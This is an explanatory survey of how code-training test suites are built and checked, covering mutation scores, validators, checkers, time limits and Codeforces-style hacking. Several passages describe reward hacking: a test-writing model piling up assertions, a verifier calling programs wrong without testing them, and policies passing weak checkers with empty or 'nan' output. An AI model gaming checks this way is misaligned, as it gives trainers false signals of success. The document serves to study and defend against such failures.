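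Deliberately wrong solutions cover only the mistakes the setter thought of. Mutation tools don't depend on the setter's judgement, so they will change even a boundary that every setter believes to be safe. Mutants also take much less labour to produce. The two methods complement each other, and a trainer with a reference solution can use both. It is harder to say how many false positives deliberately wrong solutions prevent, because the ICPC and Kattis documents prescribe the practice without measuring its effect.

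Setters also check whether the inputs are varied enough. Verhoeff and colleagues note that a program can pass by guessing when the only possible answers are yes and no, and they recommend using enough separate test files to prevent this. Random guessing passes ten such tests about once in a thousand attempts, so a policy that makes millions of attempts will pass this way many times, though a contestant rarely would. Codeforces' founder, MikeMirzayanov, describes an automatic warning in Polygon that appears when no test reaches the lower or upper limit of a variable in the problem statement. This coverage check is based on the problem rather than on any program, so it can reveal a missing boundary test even if every known solution overlooks the same case. It doesn't check combinations of values, so it could miss a case like the list 5 −1 5, which sits at no obvious boundary.

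### Mutation scores for tests that models write

Language models now write many of the tests used to judge other models' code, and researchers often grade those tests by coverage or mutation score. The usefulness of these scores depends on how well they predict whether tests catch real bugs. Earlier research on human-written tests produced mixed results. A 2017 study listed in the survey by Papadakis and colleagues found that bug detection was strongly connected to mutation score but only weakly to line and branch coverage. A 2014 study, which used mutants in place of real bugs, found that the link between coverage and detection became weak when it compared test suites of equal size.

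*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis for tests written by 11 language models. Some models were run with reasoning both on and off, which made 13 settings. The models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 methods from large Java projects. Each method had a known bug and a known fix, and a suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

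When the models saw the fixed version, those with higher average mutation scores also detected more bugs. The correlation across the 13 settings was 0.863, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was still 0.833 when every suite had ten tests, so the better models' advantage did not come only from writing more tests. Within any one model, however, the correlation was weak. A model was not much more likely to detect the bug in a method where its tests killed more mutants.

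The result supports using mutation score to choose which model should write tests. It gives little support for using the score to decide which of that model's test suites to trust, a decision that a trainer with thousands of problems must make far more often. Mutation score also had no clear advantage for choosing a model, since average branch coverage, which takes much less computation, had a correlation of 0.861. With only 13 data points, neither measure's correlation is precise.

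When the models saw the faulty version, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, both across models and within a single model. One faulty method treated two pieces of text with the same letters as different because Java stored them in different types of object, and a model that read this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Mutation analysis could not be applied because it starts from tests that pass on the given program, which excludes the tests that expose its bug. A trainer who generates tests from the policy's own attempt is therefore in a worse position than one who generates them from a sound reference solution, however high the coverage.

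A model can also write the mutants. Kiele and colleagues gave models a problem, a correct solution and its existing tests, and asked for a subtle bug that the tests would miss. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and confirmed the bugs with EvalPlus, which has about 80 times as many tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a confirmed bug on 87.8% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12.2% when it could not see the tests. Only 4.4% of the mutants from mutmut, a tool that changes code by fixed rules, were confirmed bugs that the original tests missed.

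The last comparison overstates the language model's advantage. Mutmut made about 17 mutants per problem, so its 4.4% amounts to 126 confirmed bugs, not far behind Gemini's 144, though some problems may account for several of mutmut's. The model's bugs were also not clearly harder to detect. Typically, between 10% and 30% of the larger suite's tests caught them, much as for the other methods. The model does have a much higher yield, which matters when a person has to examine each surviving mutant. With GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, the time per confirmed bug was 36.6 seconds, compared with 54.0 for mutmut.

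Some of Gemini's mutants survived the larger suites as well. One of the researchers examined all 65 such survivors from HumanEval and a second benchmark, MBPP, and judged that 49 were real bugs EvalPlus had missed, 9 were equivalent to the correct program, and 7 relied on ambiguities in the problem statements. A single reviewer may have misjudged some of them, but surviving mutants from a capable model still seem worth examining.

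The same experiment also implies that a model that can see the tests can usually write a wrong program that passes them, at least when there are this few tests. The researchers explicitly asked for such programs, so the 87.8% measures the ability to write them rather than a tendency to do so.

A further possibility is to train the test writer on mutation score directly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, did this with GRPO. Their model writes tests one after another, and its reward depends on what each new test adds. A test that fails on the correct program brings a large penalty and ends the sequence. One that passes but kills no new mutant brings a smaller penalty, which grows as the sequence gets longer. Otherwise the reward rises with

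Δ = the sum of the weights w_m of all mutants m that this test kills and no earlier test killed

where mutants in more complex code have larger weights. One of the problems asks whether rotating a list can put it in order, and a mutant of the solution skips the first rotation it should try. The list 3 4 5 1 2 doesn't expose the fault because a later rotation sorts it. The list 2 1 does, so a model that had already written the longer test would still earn a reward for the shorter one. The reward also includes a bonus for well-chosen assertions, the statements that check a result. Zhu and colleagues capped it to stop the model from piling up assertions to collect more, so the test writer needed protection against reward hacking too.

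They then used the tests to pick the best of ten candidate programs for each problem in HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval. CodeRM-8B is the test-writing model that MIST-RL started from, and Qwen3-14B is a larger general-purpose model.

| Test writer | Tests per problem | Mutants killed | Problems with a correct program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 45.53% | 45.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 58.69% | 44.51% |
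| MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.03% | 48.78% |

MIST-RL did very well on the measure it was trained for, killing far more mutants than CodeRM-8B with fewer tests. Its gain in choosing correct solutions was much smaller. It chose correctly on 48.78% of 164 problems, compared with 45.73% for CodeRM-8B, a difference of five problems. With 20 candidates per problem, the difference shrank to two. Qwen3-14B killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B but chose correctly slightly less often, and with 20 candidates it was correct on ten fewer problems.

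One likely reason is that mutation score measures how well a test suite rejects wrong programs, but not whether it accepts correct ones. MIST-RL's tests had a pass rate of 74.86% on the correct solutions, so many of them would reject a correct program. A trainer who has a reference solution can discard those tests. When someone is choosing among candidate programs without a reference solution, a mistaken test may eliminate the only correct one.

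## Input validators, output checkers and time limits

A test can reject a correct program because the test input breaks the rules in the problem statement, or because the judge accepts only one of several correct outputs. Contest organisers write a separate program to guard against each fault, usually with testlib, a C++ library that dates from 2005. According to MikeMirzayanov, problem setters use it for the IOI, ICPC regional contests and every Codeforces round.

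### The programs behind a contest problem

Testlib supports four kinds of helper program. A generator produces test inputs, including those too long to type by hand, such as a list of 100,000 numbers. A validator confirms that each input obeys the problem statement. A checker decides whether a contestant's output is right. An interactor exchanges messages with the contestant's program in problems that require it.

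Validators are mostly simple. In a Codeforces tutorial, I_love_Hoang_Yen gives an example of about ten lines. The call `inf.readInt(1, 100, "n")` reads one integer and stops with an error message naming n if the value is out of range. Other calls require a single space or the end of a line, and the validator fails if it finds anything else. This strictness matters because a stray second space can crash a Python program that splits each line at single spaces, while a C++ program reads the same line without trouble.

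Codeforces requires a validator for every problem. Even very experienced setters make mistakes without one. *CodeContests+* recounts that Problem J at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test. A validator can also contradict the problem statement. After an incident that affected a few contestants, MikeMirzayanov added a warning to Polygon for when the limits in the two differ. The warning covers only simple numerical limits, so it won't appear if a setter forgot to check, for example, that a graph has no cycles.

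In an interactive problem, a program might have to find a secret number from 1 to 1,000,000 by asking whether it is larger than other numbers. Twenty questions are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The interactor answers the questions and rejects a program that asks too many. It can also leave the secret number undecided and always give the answer that keeps more possibilities open, so that a program relying on lucky guesses runs out of questions. The *CodeContests+* training dataset excludes interactive problems.

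### Problems with many right answers

Suppose a program receives a set of tasks, with arrows showing which must come before others, and has to print an order that respects every arrow (a topological sort). If the arrows form a loop, no such order exists, so the validator must reject the input.

Take four tasks and two arrows, 1 → 3 and 2 → 3. Tasks 1 and 2 must both come before 3, and task 4 can go anywhere, so 8 of the 24 possible orders are correct. Three textbook methods give three different answers:

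| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Always take the lowest-numbered task available | 1 2 3 4 |
| Keep the available tasks in a queue | 1 2 4 3 |
| Follow the arrows by depth-first search, then reverse the finishing order | 4 2 1 3 |

If the judge compares outputs with a stored answer of 1 2 3 4, it rejects two of these three correct programs. It can't store every correct answer, because a graph with n nodes can have up to n! of them. A graph with 20 nodes and no arrows has about 2.4 × 10^18.

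In training, exact comparison can penalize correct programs as well as withhold their reward. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct but only one prints the stored order. Under GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other three correct ones get −0.38, the same as the wrong programs. With a checker that accepts any valid order, all four would get +1.00. Exact comparison therefore trains the policy to break ties the way the reference solution does, which has nothing to do with solving the problem.

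A checker can test the order itself, but it is easy to write one that accepts too much. Suppose it goes through the printed tasks and rejects the output only if an arrow points from a later task to an earlier one. It accepts all 8 correct orders. It also accepts 1 2 3, which leaves out task 4, and it accepts an empty output, which has no tasks in the wrong order. A program that prints nothing would pass every test, and a policy could hardly find a simpler one. A sound checker needs a few more lines:

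```
read exactly n integers, each from 1 to n
reject if any integer appears twice
reject if anything follows them
for each arrow a -> b:
    reject if a comes after b
accept
```

With n integers from 1 to n and no repeats, every task must appear exactly once.

A testlib checker reads three files: the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. It can ignore the jury's answer for topological sorting, where any valid order is accepted, but it needs that file when a problem asks for the best answer. Zlobober's Codeforces guide to checkers uses the problem of finding the heaviest path between two points in a network. Its example of a bad checker confirms that the contestant's path exists, then rejects it unless its weight equals the jury's. In the sample, the jury's path has a weight of 8. If the jury had mistakenly chosen another path with a weight of 6, this checker would reject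 a contestant who found the heavier one.

The good version of the checker uses the same function to read and check both the contestant's path and the jury's. If the contestant's path is heavier, the checker returns a separate verdict, Fail, so that the jury can investigate. An all-or-nothing reward would lose this warning and train the policy away from an answer better than the reference solution's.

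The guide also warns that a checker can accept nonsense output. If a program must print the length of a list and then its items, a checker that doesn't limit the length will treat −5 the same as 0, because the loop that reads the items never starts. Some requirements can't be checked from a single run. A commenter on the guide describes problems in which a program must encode information and later decode it. If the program does both in one run, it can keep a copy of the original and skip the encoding, so the judge has to run it twice.

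### Answers that are nearly equal

Two correct programs may round a decimal answer differently, so a judge should accept any number close enough to the jury's. One of the ready-made checkers in *CodeContests+* uses a tolerance of one in a million. It accepts p in place of the jury's answer j if

|p − j| ≤ 10^−6 or |p − j| ≤ 10^−6 × |j|

A Codeforces user, fonmagnus, had a program rejected because it printed 40759600 when the jury's answer was 40759558. C++ prints six significant digits by default. The rule above allowed an error of at most 40.76, and the error was 42. Codeforces accepted the program once it printed more digits. The first verdict was harsh but not a false negative, because the required precision is part of the task. A judge that compared text exactly might have rejected both versions, depending on how many zeros each printed after the decimal point.

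A tolerance also creates ways to pass without solving the problem. If every answer in a test suite is a probability below one in a million, a program that always prints 0 passes. Python reads "nan" as a special value meaning "not a number", and any check of whether that value is larger than a number returns false. A Python checker that rejects an output only when the error is larger than the tolerance will therefore accept "nan" on every test.

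### Checkers for training data

In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of 34,757 Python training problems needed a checker, and it picked 14.57%. About four-fifths of those allowed several outputs, and the rest needed a numerical tolerance. On the selected problems, exact comparison rejected 59.01% of the reference solutions. Codeforces problems may need checkers more often, since *CodeContests+* estimates that about a quarter of them have several valid answers.

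Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without model-written checkers. They measured the share of problems each trained model solved on the first attempt in two versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

| Training problems | Benchmark version | Before training | Exact comparison | With checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 selected | v5 | 25.09% | 27.24% | 33.15% |
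| 1,200 selected | v6 | 27.21% | 27.94% | 32.35% |
| All 26,000 | v5 | 25.09% | 37.19% | 38.17% |
| All 26,000 | v6 | 27.21% | 34.12% | 36.03% |

The 1,200 problems were those whose reference solutions failed exact comparison but passed with a checker, so the large gains on them are a best case for checkers. The full set, which included 2,800 problems that needed checkers, is a better guide for someone training a model. Its gains were only one and two points, and chance differences between training runs could account for much of them. The evidence about checkers is still unusually clean, because the two runs used the same problems and differed only in how they judged outputs.

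Checkers also accept some wrong programs. Zheng and colleagues compared model-written checkers with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems from *AetherCode*, using 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
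| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the checkers for the training experiment. If one program in ten is correct, its error rates imply that only about 43% of the programs its checkers accept are correct. Exact comparison never accepts a wrong output as long as the stored answer is right. Switching from exact comparison to model-written checkers therefore removes some false negatives but adds false positives, and the training gains are the net result of both effects.

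*CodeContests+* tests each checker by running it on the sample output from the problem statement, using that output as both the contestant's output and the jury's answer. This catches some checkers that are too strict, but a checker that accepts everything also passes. *ScaleBox* also requires the checker to reject empty or known wrong outputs, which would catch the careless topological-sort checker above.

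*CodeHacker* uses a model to look for wrong outputs that a checker accepts and right outputs that it rejects, and the model repairs the checker if it finds either. It tests and repairs validators the same way, using illegal inputs and unusual legal ones. Because the model may be wrong about which outputs are right, it works with very small inputs and explains each answer step by step, and a second model reviews the result. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mainly on hard problems. Writing a checker or validator can be as hard as solving the contest problem when, for example, the checker must decide whether two graphs have the same structure, or the validator must confirm that a graph has a route visiting every node exactly once.

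Other developers use simpler forms of review. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a model reviews and corrects each finished checker, while *CodeContests-O* (2026) revises the checker together with the generator. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) avoids the difficulty by excluding every problem that needs a checker, much as Liu and colleagues did in their study of accepted solutions. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but the results don't apply to a sizeable share of contest problems.

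### Replacing the tests in CodeContests

*CodeContests+* is the most thorough attempt to bring these practices into a training dataset. It builds on CodeContests, the 13,610-problem dataset released with AlphaCode. Because contest sites don't publish their full tests, CodeContests relies largely on mutated inputs, which can easily break a problem's rules. For example, adding one arrow to a graph may create a loop, which leaves a topological-sort problem with no answer.

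After removing unsuitable problems, the ByteDance team had 11,690 left and used two language-model agents to write new tests for them. The generator agent lists the constraints in the problem statement, considers mistakes contestants might make, and writes a generator with about 20 commands for inputs of different sizes and kinds. The validator agent writes a validator, and when an input fails validation, the generator agent receives the error message and revises its program. A reference solution then produces the expected outputs.

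Testlib makes this process repeatable by deriving the random seed from the command. The same command produces the same input on any computer, and adding a meaningless label produces a different input. Running every command between one and five times gives an average of 25 to 98 tests per problem. A trainer can use fewer tests to save computation, and an evaluator can use more.

The team also ran the new validators on the 1.18 million mutated tests in the old dataset, and only 67.1% passed. That figure depends on the validators, which can reject legal inputs or accept illegal ones. The team tests each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which can reveal the first kind of error, but it has no automatic way to find a constraint that the validator agent overlooked.

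The team's printed example of a validator has such a gap. The problem asks for the fewest colours needed to paint a map, and the statement promises that no two countries share any area. The validator checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another, or whether two borders cross. If an input lists the same square twice, every corner lies on the other square's border and no borders cross, so the validator accepts two countries that overlap completely.

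To measure the quality of the tests, the team used 1.72 million submissions already labeled correct or incorrect, covering 10,166 problems with up to 100 of each per problem. For more than 4,000 problems, the old tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, but only because they rejected nearly everything. Most attempts at these problems would therefore teach the policy nothing.

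The team blames illegal inputs and missing checkers. The number is still surprising, because AlphaCode's filter kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. Most correct programs should not fail on inputs that pass this filter, even illegal ones. The missing checkers may have caused more of the wrong rejections, on the original contest tests, which did not go through the filter.

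The largest version of the new dataset had nearly twice as many problems as the old dataset whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Even the smallest version, with a quarter as many tests as the old dataset, had over 80% more such problems. Choosing tests carefully therefore mattered more than having many of them, though adding tests within the new dataset still helped.

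The effect on training was smaller. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with a reward of +1 if the code passed every test and −1 otherwise. The scores below are shares of LiveCodeBench problems solved, averaged over 15 attempts.

| Difficulty | Old tests | New tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.958 | 0.965 | +0.007 |
| Medium | 0.786 | 0.812 | +0.026 |
| Hard | 0.329 | 0.340 | +0.011 |
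| All | 0.622 | 0.637 | +0.015 |

It is unclear whether both runs used the same problems. The team reports using an identical set for both, to isolate test quality, but later says the new run used a "Verified" subset, for which both accuracy rates are at least 90%, and the other run used the original CodeContests. Both descriptions can be true only if the team restricted the old tests to the same subset. If it did not, part of the gain may come from choosing better problems.

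Even if the problems were identical, the comparison would change both kinds of error at once, because legal inputs and proper checkers reduce false negatives and harder tests reduce false positives. The old tests for thousands of problems rejected nearly every correct program, so false negatives alone could explain a gain of this size. The experiment supports using better tests, but it doesn't show how much the policy benefited from no longer being rewarded for wrong programs.

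### Time limits and slow programs

A time limit catches slow programs only if at least one test is large enough. Consider again the block-sum task and the program that tries every block. If a computer performs 100 million steps a second, and each block takes one step, the program needs roughly this long:

| Numbers in the list | Blocks to try | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.005 seconds |
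| 10,000 | about 50 million | 0.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 50 seconds |

The single-pass method needs about a thousandth of a second even for the longest list, so with a two-second limit, only the last test distinguishes the two programs. A language model that writes tests directly, one number at a time, is unlikely to produce such a test, and *CodeContests+* notes that a model cannot write out a graph with a million nodes. A generator can do so with a short loop.

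A time limit that is too tight rejects correct programs. The two methods above differ so much that almost any limit separates them, but the gap is often narrower. For 100,000 items, a method that takes n√n steps does only about 19 times as much work as one that takes n log n. The same method can run tens of times slower in Python than in C++, so a limit that separates these n√n and n log n methods in C++ may reject both in Python.

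Busy servers make this worse during training. Kattis measures processor time, but *ScaleBox* sets its limits in elapsed time, which includes any wait for a free processor. It limits both each test and the whole session. A correct program could therefore fail because other programs were running, or because its times on individual tests, each within the limit, added up to more than the session limit. *CodeContests+* reduced this risk by giving each running program its own two processor cores, which took 17,000 cores in its evaluation system.

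Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis* (2026), use "slow positive" for a correct but inefficient program that the tests accept. In a contest this is a false positive, so the separate name is mainly useful for training problems that state no time limit. Ye and colleagues argue that rewarding such programs encourages reward hacking, because the policy can get full reward without finding an efficient method.

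*Themis* also uses model-written validators and generators. The validators, and then a run of the reference solution, removed between 24% and 48% of the generated inputs, depending on the model. Ye and colleagues asked models of different sizes to write flawed solutions to help choose a small set of tests for training, expecting weaker models to often use slower methods. They kept the tests that exposed these solutions, along with the longest inputs, which catch slow programs, and the shortest, which catch boundary mistakes. This left about 20 tests per problem. They also tried choosing tests by code coverage and other adequacy criteria, but these did not work well for contest problems.

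When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the small suites caught 94.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. The 94.7% figure probably overstates how well *Themis* performs, because Ye and colleagues produced the flawed solutions for this evaluation the same way as the ones they used to select the tests.

They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on problems from TACO, a large collection of contest problems, using either its own tests or the new ones. These are the shares of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

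| Model | Before training | TACO's tests | *Themis* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

All four models did better with the new tests, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The gains were clearest on medium problems, at 1.6 to 3.3 points. On hard problems, where efficient methods presumably matter most, three models did better with the new tests and one did worse. Training on either set of tests helped far more than switching from the old set to the new one.

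Ye and colleagues describe TACO's tests as carefully written by human experts, but *CodeContests+* lists them as generated by a language model. Whoever wrote them, almost 40% of TACO's problems had five tests or fewer, so the comparison was not with well-tested contest problems.

A further experiment used KodCode, a set of synthetic coding problems. With 10,000 random problems, rewards quickly rose to nearly 1, which left GRPO with little to learn from. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Ye and colleagues blame false positives, though easy problems would have the same effect. Removing problems that were easy or had too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and adding *Themis* tests raised it to 19.4%.

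None of these experiments isolates the effect of slow positives. The new suites differed from the old ones in the number of tests, the mistakes they covered and the size of their inputs, and any of these differences could have produced the gains. Isolating the effect would require training one model with the large inputs and another without them, while keeping every other test the same.

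## Hacking phases, in which rivals break accepted programs

Problem setters write their validators, checkers and most of their tests before they see the submitted programs. Some contests also let rivals read an accepted program and look for a legal input on which it fails, called a hack.

### How a hacking phase works

TopCoder, an older contest site, followed its coding phase with a separate challenge phase in which contestants tried to break one another's programs. Codeforces combined the two phases in its own rules. Its founder chose the word "hack" partly because TopCoder might want "challenge" for itself.

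During an ordinary Codeforces round, the judge runs each program on only a few preliminary tests, or pretests. According to the original rules, there are 2 to 10 pretests, and they usually omit the largest inputs and the corner cases. A contestant whose program passes may lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit. The contestant may then read programs for that problem by others in the same "room". Rooms are random groups of about 20 people in the original rules and about 40 in a later version by MikeMirzayanov.

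The attacker submits an input, or a program that prints one. The judge ignores an input that breaks the problem's rules. The attacker gains 100 points if the target program fails on the input and loses 50 if it passes. When it fails, its author also loses the points for that problem. A user guide by qwexd gives the same figures for the site's main rounds.

An author who hasn't locked the problem can submit a corrected program, which must pass the pretests and the input that broke the old version. The author never sees that input. After the round, the judge runs the surviving programs on the final tests.

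Codeforces' educational and lower-division rounds use open hacking instead. *Educational Codeforces Round 162* (awoo, 2024) gave everyone 12 hours after the contest to hack any program, and let them copy it and test it on their own computers. Hackers neither gain nor lose points in this phase. The judge then reruns all accepted programs on the successful hacks, according to *Codeforces Round 1047 (Div. 3)* (Proof_by_QED, 2025).

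The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site run by leading young competitors, adds each successful hack to a permanent set of extra tests and then rejudges every full-score program for the problem (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Problem Solving*).

| | Ordinary Codeforces round | Open hacking on Codeforces | UOJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | During the contest | For 12 hours afterwards | At any time |
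| Programs open to attack | Those in the same room | Anyone's | Anyone's |
| Programs that must pass the new test | The target's next version | All accepted programs | All full-score programs, now and later |

The last row matters most to anyone building a test suite. In the comments on the original Codeforces rules, one user worried that a wrong program might survive because the person who knew how to break it was in another room. Rerunning everyone's program on every hack removes this dependence on room assignment.

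### What each rule prevents

Suppose an attacker thinks an attempt will succeed with probability p. At 100 points for a success and −50 for a failure, the expected gain is

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

which is positive only if p is above one third. An attacker therefore needs a particular fault in mind. Without the penalty, the expected gain would be 100p, and every guess would be worth making. A commenter on the original rules expected the penalty to stop people from flooding the judge with guesses. Open hacking, which has no penalty, suggests that the commenter was right. In a discussion started by Um_nik, a contestant who also sets problems, one user describes a rival whose scripts make a few thousand attempts after each Division 3 round.

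The 100 points compensate attackers for time they could have spent solving another problem. Some people keep hacking old programs for no reward, so points aren't the only possible motive. In an open phase, breaking a higher-placed rival's program also improves the attacker's rank.

Attackers who can read a program can target its specific flaws instead of guessing inputs, which is why Codeforces bans deliberately unreadable code. Codeforces did not originally let attackers copy the text of a rival's program, and neither did TopCoder. A commenter called this restriction essential to prevent automated challenges. It keeps hacking a contest of skill, but a trainer who only wants to find wrong programs has no reason to adopt it. Locking has a similar purpose, because without it a contestant could read a better method in a rival's program and use it in a new submission.

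Hselected inputs must be checked because invalid ones may crash a correct program. For example, a program may crash on an empty list if the problem specifies at least one number. UOJ therefore runs the validator first, then the reference solution to get the right answer, and then the target program. The reference solution can also be wrong. According to *Is it possible to hack authors' solutions?*, another Codeforces discussion, this happens rarely, partly because a coordinator and several testers check the solution beforehand. UOJ sends any hack that breaks the reference solution to its administrators.

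The judge also gives credit only for an input that breaks the program, and *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters. The researchers trained a model to decide whether contest programs were correct, using a collection in which 85% were wrong. When the reward depended only on the verdict, it rose during training, but the model's accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average number of tool runs per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. It had apparently learned to call programs wrong without testing them. Deng and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct rejection with no supporting input received only 0.05 out of 1, while a legal input that broke the program added 0.75.

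### Making two strings collide

An attack on hashing shows how much an attacker can gain from reading one program. Hashing turns a string into a number, so that a program can compare numbers instead of whole strings. Suppose a problem asks how many different strings a list contains, and a contestant's program counts the different hashes. To calculate a hash, it starts at 0 and goes through the string. At each letter it multiplies by 31, adds the letter's standard character code, and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000,000,007. The codes for A, B and a are 65, 66 and 97, so

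hash("Aa") = 65 × 31 + 97 = 2,112

hash("BB") = 66 × 31 + 66 = 2,112

On a list of just these two strings, the program prints 1 instead of 2. Random testing would rarely find this fault. A list of 1,000 long random strings contains about 500,000 pairs, and each pair has about a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding, so such a test exposes the fault about once in 2,000 tries.

If the contestant had used 131 in place of 31, the two hashes would be 8,612 and 8,712, and this input would do no harm. But an attacker who knows the multiplier q and the divisor m can construct another. The task is to find a list of whole numbers d_0, d_1, d_2 and so on, each small enough to be the difference between two letters and not all zero, such that

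d_0 + d_1 q + d_2 q² + … is a multiple of m

Two strings that differ letter by letter by these amounts have the same hash.

*CodeHacker*, a system in which a language model attacks contest programs, chooses its method for finding hash collisions by the number of possible hash values, m. If m is about a billion, it can generate random strings until two share a hash, with an even chance of success after about 1.18√m strings, or roughly 37,000. If m is about 2^64, that method would need around 5 billion strings, so the system instead uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding small whole-number solutions to equations, to calculate the differences between colliding strings directly.

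The defence is to choose q at random when the program starts, because the attacker must commit to an input before knowing q. In Um_nik's discussion, users disagree about whether people who hash with fixed numbers deserve to fail. One calls hashing a way to avoid learning the proper method, and others reply that a probabilistic method is just as valid. Under contest rules, the program with a fixed multiplier is wrong because a legal input breaks it. Xu and colleagues nevertheless left such hacks out of their benchmark, on the grounds that they exploit particular constants rather than faulty logic.

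### A million attempts on Codeforces

*Codehacks* is a dataset of hacks that people made on Codeforces. In November 2024, Hort and Moonen used the site's public interface to collect records of 1,002,339 attempts. Of these, 393,382 (39%) succeeded, although their chart shows 42.1%. Another 15.4% broke the problem's rules.

About half of the attempts succeeded, excluding illegal inputs and other invalid submissions. That is well above the one in three an attacker needs to break even, but the record also includes open phases, in which failed attempts carried no penalty. About three-quarters of the successful hacks made the target print a wrong answer, and just over a fifth made it exceed the time limit.

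The dataset contains 288,617 of the successful hacks, covering 5,578 problems. Hort and Moonen had to drop the other 104,765 because the interface shortens long inputs. This probably removed many of the hacks against slow programs, which usually need large inputs, so a trainer who adds *Codehacks* to a test suite will be better protected against wrong answers than against slow programs.

Only 2,196 hacks come with the program they broke. Codeforces doesn't allow automated collection of its source code, so Hort and Moonen could match hacks only to programs in a dataset from 2018. A hack without its program is still a useful test, but it is harder to tell which mistake the hack exposes or to teach a model how someone found it.

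The hacks are concentrated on easier problems. Codeforces may have more easy problems, and Hort and Moonen also suggest that the less experienced contestants who solve them write code that is easier to break. In an ordinary round, hard problems also give hackers fewer programs to attack, because few people in a room have solved them. The concentration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that easier problems have worse tests.

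### CodeHacker

Before attacking any programs, *CodeHacker* repairs its validators and checkers. Some of the validators it took from *CodeContests+* were too strict and others too loose. One problem allowed memory blocks of size 2^b, with b from 0 to 29, but its validator required b to be at least 1, so it rejected every test with a block of size 1. Another problem allowed at most 100,000 friendships in a social network, but its validator allowed almost 2 million, enough to make a correct program run out of time.

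Repairing the validators reduced the share of wrong programs that the existing tests rejected, from 82.18% to 82.08% on problems with several valid outputs, since a few had failed only because of illegal inputs.

The attack itself begins with an analysis of the target. The model reads the program, runs it on small trial inputs, and uses Python to calculate such things as the number of steps in the worst case or whether a value will overflow. It then has three strategies:

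- stress tests, which use the largest permitted inputs or extreme structures such as a tree with only one long branch
- inputs the model designs for the fault it suspects
- collisions against fixed hashes

In each case, the model writes a program that prints the input. If a designed input fails to break the target, the model can revise it, for up to five rounds in total.

The targets were wrong programs that the original contest judge had rejected but the tests in *CodeContests+* accepted. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of them and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.40%. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.76%. GPT-5-Mini's rate fell to 46.60% without the chance to revise, but only to 49.86% without the initial analysis. The analysis may matter less than it seems because the model designing the inputs can read the program itself. Collisions were relevant to about 0.4% of the targets and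 broke all of those.

With the hacks added, the tests for 2,000 problems rejected about 96% of wrong programs, up from about 85%. Part of that gain came from the model writing the hacks against wrong programs from the same collection, so the tests probably reject a smaller share of unfamiliar wrong programs.

The stronger tests also lowered models' scores on contest problems. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted answers had been wrong. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted answers had been wrong. If weaker models' accepted answers are generally wrong more often, false positives will be most common early in training.

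*CodeHacker* also includes a training experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an all-or-nothing reward, using either the *CodeContests+* tests or the improved set. They then tested it on 287 problems from LiveCodeBench, all from AtCoder, while the training problems came from Codeforces. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved on one attempt:

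| Difficulty | Problems | Before training | *CodeContests+* tests | Improved tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium | 68 | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Hard | 152 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| All | 287 | 122 | 126 | 134 |

The model trained with the improved tests solved eight more problems, or six more when it had five attempts at each. The result is encouraging, but the difference is small enough that another pair of training runs might not reproduce it. The improved set also had repaired validators and checkers, so the hacks may not account for the whole gain.

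### How well models hack compared with how well they solve

Xu and colleagues built UOJ-Bench from the records of the Chinese site. Its harder hacking test has 1,046 programs that passed a problem's standard tests but were later broken by a human user. A model gets the problem and the program, is told the program has a bug, and must write code that prints a legal input exposing the bug. The benchmark also includes 672 problems for models to solve themselves.

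| Model | Problems solved | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.6% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 28.2% |
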